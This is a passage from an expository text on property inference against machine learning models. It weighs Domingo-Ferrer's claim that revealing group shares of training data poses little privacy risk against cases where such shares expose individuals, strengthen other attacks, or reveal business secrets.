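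Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their method to hide facts that should be public, such as demographic bias in the training data. An auditor who estimated group shares from a chatbot's text would then infer a balanced set of patients even if the developer had trained on very few women.

### How much harm can a group share do?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no significant risk to privacy because it reveals a general fact about a data set, which can hardly expose any particular person in it. For example, learning that 60% of a hospital's patients are women doesn't reveal anyone's diagnosis. Property inference might embarrass developers, but that doesn't breach a patient's privacy. He makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together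 without sharing their data. If one phone's data consist of its owner's health measurements, a property of that data set is a fact about the owner.

The exception also applies beyond phones. If an investigator found that nearly all of a clinic's training patients had HIV, anyone known to be in the data would be revealed as someone who probably had HIV. Domingo-Ferrer recognises this danger for membership inference, but the disclosure can also depend on knowing the group share.

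A group share can also improve attacks on individuals. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used estimated shares to adjust a membership attack on an image classifier, which raised the attack's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.9%. They also used the shares to build a balanced training set for an attack that infers a hidden attribute of a single image. This raised that attack's accuracy from 50.0% to 89.4%, though the attacker also had access to the model's internals.

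These cases qualify Domingo-Ferrer's argument without overturning it, since most group shares reveal very little about any one person. A stronger reply is that revealing group shares can also harm organizations. In *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat group shares as business secrets. Their example is a bank's loan default rate, since news of a high rate could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. In their study of chatbots, Huang and colleagues mention a company that doesn't want competitors to know it mainly serves people on low incomes, and a hospital that fears stigma if people learn how many of its patients have HIV.

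If a bank shares the prediction table from the simple logistic regression described earlier, anyone who has the table can calculate the default rate by averaging one column. To hide that rate, the bank would have to keep the predictions confidential, or add noise to them and make the audit less accurate.

Juarez and colleagues aim to expose a group's share of the training data. A company whose model works badly for one group can say that the group is harder to predict. Evidence that the company trained the model on very few people from that group makes this excuse less convincing and suggests a remedy of collecting more data. They caution that under-representation doesn't always cause a gap in accuracy, and that a gap can have other causes.

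One of Domingo-Ferrer's examples of a harmless property is that a developer trained an image generator mainly on pictures of white men. He is right that this exposes none of the men. But a fairness auditor would look for this kind of fact, and a developer might want to keep it secret for that reason.
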